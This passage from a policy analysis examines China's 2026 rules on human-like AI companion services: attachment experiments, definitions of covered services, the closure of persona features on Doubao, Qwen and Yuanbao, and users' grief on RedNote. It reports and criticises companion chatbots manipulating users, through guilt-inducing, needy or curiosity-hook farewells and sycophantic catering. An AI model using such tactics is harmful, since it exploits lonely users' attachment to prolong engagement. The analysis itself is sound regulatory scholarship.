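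So the chatbot's behaviour causes some attachment, but the experiment does not establish that it causes most of it. Sadness at parting increased over the month even among people with the cold versions. Discussing personal matters raised reliance by nearly 9 points, about three times the effect of a warm manner. A critic could attribute this effect to the product, since companion apps invite such talk, but people also discuss their troubles with plain assistants. The participants were ordinary adults who chatted briefly with a character they had not chosen. The effect on someone with an AI boyfriend could be much larger, or it could be smaller if that person would become attached to almost any chatbot.

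A rule that limits warmth could backfire, because attachment peaked at +0.5 and was lower at +1, where people seem to have found the AI off-putting. If a regulator ordered a provider to tone down an overbearing character, users could become more attached to it. The typical model released in 2025 behaved like a version at about +0.28, fairly close to the peak.

The dependence pop-up does not change how the character behaves. Once the user closes it, the character can immediately write that it has missed them all day. But warnings and design are not entirely separate. Sofi sees timed interruptions as a change to the interaction itself, because they break the absorbed state in which people overuse a product. He was writing about the draft, whose time reminder was stronger than the one in the final rules.

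Providers have a financial motive to keep users engaged, though not always a simple one. 董 and 汪 describe catering to users as a design choice companies make to lengthen visits and keep customers. Flourish, the app with no manipulative farewells, is a wellness product from a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time of the test. That is consistent with a financial motive, but Flourish is only one app, and Chai had a fairly low rate of manipulative farewells despite carrying advertisements.

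Providers also have some incentives not to prolong use. A customer on a flat subscription pays the same for ten minutes as for five hours, while the provider pays to compute every reply. In another experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, manipulative farewells made people more inclined to abandon the app and speak badly of it. Needy and coercive messages had the strongest effect, so companies may drop those on their own. They have less reason to give up the curiosity hook, which kept people longest and rarely annoyed them.

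### The difficulty of defining excessive catering

Even if this is right, rules on behaviour are better than warnings only if officials can apply them. Defenders of warnings can point out that a pop-up costs almost nothing, that an inspector can see whether it appears, and that it leaves adults free to carry on. Reminders may upset some lonely users, but they do not take away anyone's companion. A ban on excessive catering to users has none of these advantages. Just Security, which favours regulating dependence through design, concedes that "one person's harmless comfort is another's dependency".

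Suppose a user complains that her sister forgot her birthday. One AI character replies that the sister is selfish and does not deserve her. Another agrees that it hurts and asks whether the sister has been ill. Most people would call the first reply catering, but it is hard to tell how many such replies would make the catering excessive. A provider that fears a penalty might make every character argue with its users, which would spoil the product for a widow who only wants to talk about her day. Or it might remove the characters altogether, as several large platforms did in July.

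Kirk and colleagues found that people felt slightly better straight after talking to a warm version, though this benefit faded over the weeks. After a month, the warm versions had made no detectable difference to people's emotional or social health. Defenders of adult choice can argue that attachment without measurable harm is no reason for the state to interfere, while supporters of design rules can argue that users would lose little if companions became less warm.

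Measurement is easier than it first appears. Kirk and colleagues had a language model score how relationship-seeking 100 AI models were in their answers to the same 100 prompts. An inspector could measure catering in a similar way, by telling each companion about a quarrel in which the user was plainly in the wrong and counting how often it took the user's side. The scores would make apps comparable, but somebody would still have to judge what score is excessive.

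Rules against specific tactics avoid much of this difficulty. The audit of farewells is a good model. Its two readers almost always agreed on which replies were manipulative, and an official could repeat the audit on any Chinese app within days. According to Just Security, laws in Oregon and Washington that take effect in January 2027 bar particular tactics, such as reward loops and messages in which the chatbot acts abandoned, but only for minors. China's exit rule already covers adults. Cui Jingzi's proposed blacklist of designs that induce guilt or promise exclusivity would extend this approach to the rest of the conversation. Xin Yanyan similarly calls on regulators to turn their principles into "executable and auditable technical code".

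董 and 汪 would instead adjust the product to each user's risk. The provider would assess users before they open a customised partner or an immersive role-play, much as a bank checks whether an investment suits a customer. Low-risk users would get the ordinary safeguards. Others would get time limits, fewer functions or stronger reminders, and the provider could close the most immersive features to high-risk users who had nobody to look after them. Users could challenge the result and have a person review it. The widow would no longer be subject to a rule written for other users, but the provider would again have to detect risk, which is intrusive and prone to error, and a mistake could now restrict what a user can do rather than just trigger a pop-up.

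A provider could also test a character on volunteers for a month before release to see whether they come to want it more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues note that companies usually train models on people's reactions to single conversations, which is when a relationship-seeking AI appeals most. The Measures do not require such a trial, but a provincial office could reasonably ask about one when it reviews a safety assessment.

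For now, Chinese providers have both kinds of duty, and the warnings are much easier to fulfil. Yao Rong's point that pop-ups and a minors' mode are not enough to fulfil a platform's duty applies here too. Yao told People's Daily that the new rules extend that duty from managing content to designing the product and taking care throughout the interaction, as the risk builds up. If officials and courts agree, a provider that showed every reminder on time could still break Article 8 because of what its characters told users between reminders.

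## Which services are covered, and why some closed

These duties apply only to products that count as human-like AI services. The CAC narrowed that category between the draft and the final Measures, mainly by adding the word "sustained" (持续性).

| | Draft Article 2 | Final Article 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI simulates | Human personality, thinking and way of communicating | The same features of a "natural person" |
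| Kind of interaction | Emotional | Sustained and emotional |
| Examples | None | Emotional care, companionship and support |
| Exemptions | Only where other laws provide otherwise | Customer service, question answering, work assistants, study and scientific research, if they involve no sustained emotional interaction |

The draft definition could have covered almost any chatbot. Singer and Sheehan noted that nearly every public chatbot imitates how people talk, and that most will respond emotionally if a user prompts them to. But they doubted that the CAC wanted such a broad rule. The draft restricted the use of chats as training data, and applying that restriction to every chatbot would have damaged China's position in AI.

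The exemptions are conditional. A company cannot avoid the Measures just by calling its product a study tool, because one that sustains an emotional relationship with its pupils is still a human-like AI service. Just Security considers this the hard case for the rules, since a writing assistant not designed as a companion can become a confidant.

The Measures do not define "sustained". It could refer to one long conversation, repeated conversations over weeks, or what the developers built the product to do. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, seems to favour the last reading. In Science and Technology Daily's *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (2026), Sang says long-term memory and a fixed role can produce sustained emotional interaction, because users come to feel they are talking to a real person. A provider can check for those two features before launch, but it can't know then which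 users will come back every night. However, a test based on design would not cover someone who confides daily in a plain assistant.

Experts disagree about how clearly the rules separate tools from companions. Zhu Keli, who heads a Chinese economic research institute, says in the Beijing News article *告别“赛博恋人”？新规为AI情感陪伴戴紧箍，豆包、千问切割* (2026) that the separation is clear. Sang thinks the distinction still needs to be more explicit, and Just Security calls the key phrase murky. Zhu's view holds for products such as a spreadsheet assistant or an AI girlfriend, but much less well for a general chatbot.

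The Han Kun lawyers noted that the draft could apply to a foreign company serving people in mainland China. According to Geopolitechs, the draft did not cover tools that companies use in-house or products aimed at users abroad. Both points probably still hold under the final text.

### Hong Yanqing's two-of-three test

Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who sits on the standards committee TC260, has proposed a more technical boundary. As Singer and Sheehan describe it, Hong would check a dialogue for three features:

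- the AI can recognise emotions, and this function is currently active
- the results of that recognition affect what the AI produces
- the AI shows a "structured empathetic style"

A dialogue with any two of them would count as emotional interaction. Hong wrote about the draft, so the test does not cover whether the interaction is sustained.

The features overlap because a reply can depend on the user's mood, as the AI reads it, only if recognition is active. A mood-dependent reply is therefore enough to meet the test. Without one, the dialogue needs both active recognition and an empathetic style. Recognition is necessary in every case, so a character that speaks tenderly to everyone from a fixed script would fall outside the test.

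It is hard to say when a language model is recognising emotions. Some systems have a separate component that labels each message as sad or angry, and an inspector could see whether it was running. But even without such a component, a language model will usually reply gently to someone whose father has just died. If replying this way counts as recognition, almost every chatbot meets the test once a user mentions a feeling. If only a separate component counts, a companion app could avoid the rules by not having one.

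The test could also discourage safety features. Suppose a bank updates its customer service bot to detect distress and give suicidal customers a helpline number. The bot now recognises emotions and adjusts its replies to them, so it has two of the three features. The word "sustained" in the final Measures should keep such a bot exempt, but a standard based on Hong's test ought to state the exemption explicitly.

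Here is how the test and the final definition might apply to some common products.

| Product | Recognition active | Affects replies | Empathetic style | Hong's test | Final Article 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion app | Yes | Yes | Yes | Inside | Inside |
| General chatbot consoling a user at night | Arguably | Arguably | Usually | Probably inside | Unclear |
| Language tutor with a name | Usually not | No | Perhaps | Outside | Exempt |
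| Game character with fixed lines | No | No | Perhaps | Outside | Outside |
| AI-driven romantic character in a game | Yes | Yes | Yes | Inside | Probably inside |

The chatbot at night is the most important of these cases because so many people use general chatbots. China Daily's *Boundaries set for AI companionship* (2026) describes Zhao Jie, a 27-year-old administrator in Beijing who vented to a chatbot after someone bumped into her on the subway. A single exchange like this is emotional but hardly sustained. But Zhao became dependent on the chatbot. She always had her phone in her hand and felt anxious when she could not reach it. By then the interaction was sustained in any ordinary sense, though the product may not have changed.

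Another person in the article, the doctoral student Zhang Dian, uses AI for study and daily life but also confides in it. After a car accident in Alaska, he sent it his rental contract, wanting both advice and comfort. A provider could hardly apply the Measures only to the part of that conversation where he sought comfort. The simplest solution would be to give every user the notice and the two-hour reminder, which are easy to add. The dependence pop-up would be harder, because the provider would have to look for signs of dependence among millions of people who mostly want help with things like homework and recipes.

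An AI language tutor called Emma that corrects verbs and says "well done" is a study tool. If it detects that a pupil is frustrated and switches to easier exercises, it meets Hong's test because it has responded to an emotion. That seems too strict. The final definition is more sensible because offering easier exercises does not amount to a relationship. Emma would be more likely to lose the exemption if it remembered a pupil's break-up and asked about it every evening.

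Games are not on the list of exemptions. An innkeeper who repeats six scripted lines raises no problem, while a romantic character who remembers the player and responds to their moods is effectively a companion. A villain is harder to classify. One that detects a player's fear and taunts them for it meets Hong's test without showing any empathy, but the final definition's examples of care, companionship and support suggest that the CAC did not have villains in mind.

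董 and 汪 also find the Measures' core concepts poorly defined. They propose combining a general definition with a list of examples, and separating the duties of direct and indirect providers. Separate duties could help where one company supplies the model, another runs the app and a user writes the character. The final Article 2 already lists some examples that are easy to classify, and the TC260 standard could add harder ones.

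### What Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao withdrew

Three of China's biggest technology companies withdrew persona features from their general chatbots on or shortly before the day the Measures took effect. These features let users create or talk to named characters, which Chinese platforms call agents (智能体). Users of Doubao and Qwen could build assistants and tutors as well as companions (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*). The withdrawals therefore also removed study and work tools that the Measures would probably have exempted.

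Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Companions Disappear*, compiled the companies' arrangements from reproduced notices and press reports.

| App and owner | Users told | What closed | Users' records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | Date unclear | Agent feature, 30 June | No longer displayed after closure; users advised to copy or screenshot them first |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 4 July | Human-like and user-created agents, 10 July; wider agent functions, 15 July | Settings and chats inaccessible after closure; users advised to copy, screenshot or export them first |
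| Doubao (ByteDance) | 3 July | Agent feature, 15 July | Users could view and save them for a time; after 15 October, no viewing or recovery in the app |

Doubao's users had 12 days to say goodbye and about three months after that to save their records. Some Qwen users may have had only six days for both. Stanciuc presents Qwen's two dates as two stages, but Yuan and colleagues think the company may have revised its schedule instead.

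On the afternoon of 15 July, a Beijing News reporter could still open the agent sections of Doubao and Qwen and use the recommended functions. But Doubao no longer let the reporter create an agent, and Qwen displayed a notice about the closure. By evening, Doubao's agent tab was gone.

Doubao's notice pointed users to Maoxiang, ByteDance's companion app, where they could create new agents. Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* described the three months as time to migrate data to Maoxiang before the data was permanently deleted. But the notice did not offer to transfer old agents, and on what would happen to the data after 15 October, it said only that Doubao would handle it under its privacy policy.

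Dedicated companion apps stayed open. Besides the limits on minors described above, Xingye began requiring guardians' details for its minors' mode and offered fewer characters in that mode. Zhumengdao announced a review of existing content, clearer AI labels and a better complaints system. Sixth Tone reports that many users moved from Doubao and Qwen to several other apps, which began requiring identity checks.

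### Compliance or business choice?

Doubao gave "product function adjustments" as its reason. Qwen's notice listed "human-like interactive agents" among the categories to be closed, wording similar to the Measures' own term. Three rivals are unlikely to have adjusted the same feature in the same fortnight for unrelated reasons, so the rules very likely played some part. But Yuan and colleagues caution that the timing does not establish that the Measures caused any company's decision.

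The Measures did not require these closures. They ban virtual partners and relatives for minors, and no article forbids adults to create characters. ByteDance kept Maoxiang running and recommended it to the people who had just lost their agents on Doubao, which is the best evidence that a company could comply and stay open. Smaller firms managed to check identities, so Doubao could presumably have kept its agents for verified adults.

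Outside experts mostly explain the closures as caution. Zhu told the Beijing News that platforms cannot review every user-created agent in advance, so closing the feature was a safe way to avoid a serious compliance risk. He called this "risk isolation" and expects large companies to offer emotional services through separate apps with their own reviews and protections for minors. Huang Wenhong, of a research institute for the electronics and information industry, told Science and Technology Daily that the rules are guardrails rather than brakes. That describes the text fairly well, but some users still lost their agents on 15 July.

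The size of the apps makes Zhu's explanation plausible. According to Just Security, Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in March 2026 and Qwen had about 166 million. If only 1% of Doubao's users had made one agent each, the company would have had about 3.5 million agents to review. It also had more to lose than a companion app did, because an order to suspend the service over a side feature could have affected an assistant used by hundreds of millions of people. The company behind a companion app like Zhumengdao has to comply if it wants to keep its product.

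ByteDance may also have had commercial reasons. Some users suspected that it wanted to move people from a free feature to an app that earns more from them. The referral to Maoxiang is consistent with both that theory and Zhu's account of risk isolation, and no public internal documents settle the matter.

The short notice is harder to excuse than the closures. Doubao had the final text for 84 days before it told its users about the closure. It may have hoped for clearer guidance, or it may have decided late. But the rules did not prevent it from giving longer notice, and it could have warned users in May that their agents were at risk.

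The regulators share some of the responsibility for the closures. They left "sustained" undefined, put the rules into force long before the standard that might explain them, and made providers bear the risk of guessing wrong. Large companies could be expected to guess cautiously, so the closures were foreseeable, even though they were avoidable under the law.

### How users responded on RedNote

Yuan and colleagues have made the most detailed study of what the closures meant to users. They searched RedNote (Xiaohongshu), a social platform popular with young people in Chinese cities, for posts published between 10 April and 10 August 2026. They used a language model to narrow 4,035 posts to 1,556 that seemed relevant, then sampled 120 of these. Because 31 had become unavailable, they analysed the other 89, along with 1,425 comments and 2,005 replies. They paraphrased all quotations to protect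 people's privacy.

Many users copied their chat histories, kept their old accounts and watched for announcements in case the agents came back. One person advised others to try a transfer but not to discard the original. Another, who had talked to one companion for nearly three years, doubted that a copy of its memories and character would be the same companion.

Other users moved their companions to apps that they called "shelters" or a "new home". They reformatted chat histories, rewrote the instructions that defined the character, asked the companion to summarise its own personality, and then tested what the new version remembered. One user found that conversation flowed naturally and the companion retained details from earlier chats. Another's companion referred to events that had never happened between them. A third felt that the change in manner was like losing a lover for the second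 time.

Some users rebuilt the companion themselves, either by paying for direct access to a company's model or by running a model on their own computer. Those who paid for access still depended on a supplier that could cut them off. Running a model locally gave more control but required equipment and skill, and one user who tried it missed the companion's habit of sending messages first. When someone recommended this method, another person replied that they did not own a computer and was advised to save the records now and rebuild later.

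A few people accepted the loss. One described saying goodbye and learning to rely on themselves, while commenters under the same post urged them to keep campaigning. Others cancelled subscriptions or deleted the apps, partly in protest.

Users disagreed about whom to blame. Some blamed the regulation and compared the platforms to students blamed for failing an exam they had too little time to finish. Others thought the companies preferred business customers or wanted to push people towards paid products. One user argued in a post that if the rules had forced Doubao to act, more permissive companion apps should have faced restrictions too, and urged readers not to move to Maoxiang. A commenter objected that Maoxiang had different safeguards and was meant more for role-play. Others questioned whether those differences mattered, pointing out that Doubao had restrictions of its own.

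Users argued about tactics too. Some Doubao users wanted to flood Maoxiang with bad reviews to pressure ByteDance, and some called people who moved there "traitors". Maoxiang users replied that they could also lose their companions. People also helped strangers by sharing export tools and instructions and sorting through one another's chat records.

Many users rejected the official view that attachment to an AI is chiefly a risk. They described loneliness, family conflict and a lack of other support, and argued that removing the AI could leave people with even less. These accounts do not show that the attachments were harmless, and someone who depends heavily on an AI companion may judge this poorly. But their complaint that the closures were disproportionate has some merit, because the closures applied equally to adults and children, and to casual and devoted users.

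Some of these users would have accepted identity checks or reasonable charges if their companions could stay. Users also suggested stronger protection for minors, a right of appeal, longer notice, full export of records and time reminders. So at least some of the people the two-hour reminder was meant to protect would have preferred it to losing their companions. The researchers' search also allowed for posts about pop-ups and two-hour reminders on the apps that stayed open, but none of their five themes concerns how those reminders worked in practice.

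The study cannot show how common any of these reactions were. People who post about a lost companion are probably more upset than those who say nothing, and some commenters may never have had a companion. Posts from after the closures were also the most likely to have disappeared (14 of the 34 sampled), so the study provides less evidence about how people adapted.

### The cost of sudden closure

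The closures were far harsher than the pop-up the Measures prescribe for dependent adults, and they affected everyone who used the features, dependent or not. Dependent users, whom the rules were meant to help, had the most to lose. The student in the earlier example, who panics when her companion is offline for an hour, would have lost it permanently.

In an earlier case described by Yuan and colleagues, Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023 after action by Italy's data protection authority. Users kept the app and their accounts, but earlier research found that users grieved and that some concluded their companion was no longer the same. The Chinese closures went further by ending the conversations altogether. Just Security reports that some users mourned characters modelled on dead relatives.

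Some of the losses are not grounds for criticizing the rules, and the same article mentions parents who were relieved. The Beijing News found 344 complaints about agents on a consumer complaints site by 15 July, including one from someone who claimed to be a minor and had paid to unlock a virtual companion. The app had restricted its romantic characters, apparently without warning. If the user was a minor, the Measures required that restriction, and the user could fairly complain only about the lack of notice and being unable to find customer service.

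Some dependent users may also be better off in the long run. Zhao, the administrator in Beijing, returned to counselling after realising that she was too absorbed in her chatbot, though she made that decision herself. No study appears to have measured users' loneliness or distress before and after the closures, so it is unknown whether the closures did more harm than good. The RedNote posts show that some people suffered, which is enough to justify more care in future closures.

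The closures may also have moved users' attachments to other apps without weakening them. Someone who kept a character in an app they also used for recipes now has it in an app built for companionship, which offers other characters too. Just Security warns that users could end up with smaller companies that are slower to comply. But apps such as Maoxiang show the two-hour reminder, and regulators may find it easier to supervise a few dedicated apps than a feature inside a giant one.

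In her *South China Morning Post* article *China's crackdown on AI companions won't fill the emotional void* (2026), Phoebe Zhang makes the broader criticism that policymakers should explore how to support people who seek social comfort, instead of addressing AI misuse only superficially. Removing an AI companion does not meet its user's need for company, but such support takes years to build, and the CAC cannot order an app to provide it.

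Regulators could make closures less painful much sooner. Article 20 requires providers to announce a closure in advance where they can, but sets no minimum period. Article 16 lets users copy their chats but doesn't set a format that other services must accept, and it was not yet in force when Yuanbao closed its feature. Article 10 makes providers responsible for safety throughout a service's life, including its termination, so an official could already ask how a company plans to protect attached users when it closes a service.

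Yuan and colleagues suggest restoration periods, read-only access and optional farewells. Read-only access seems particularly well suited to rules about dependence, because users could keep the record of a relationship that mattered to them, and a provider worried about attachment would not have to keep the character talking.
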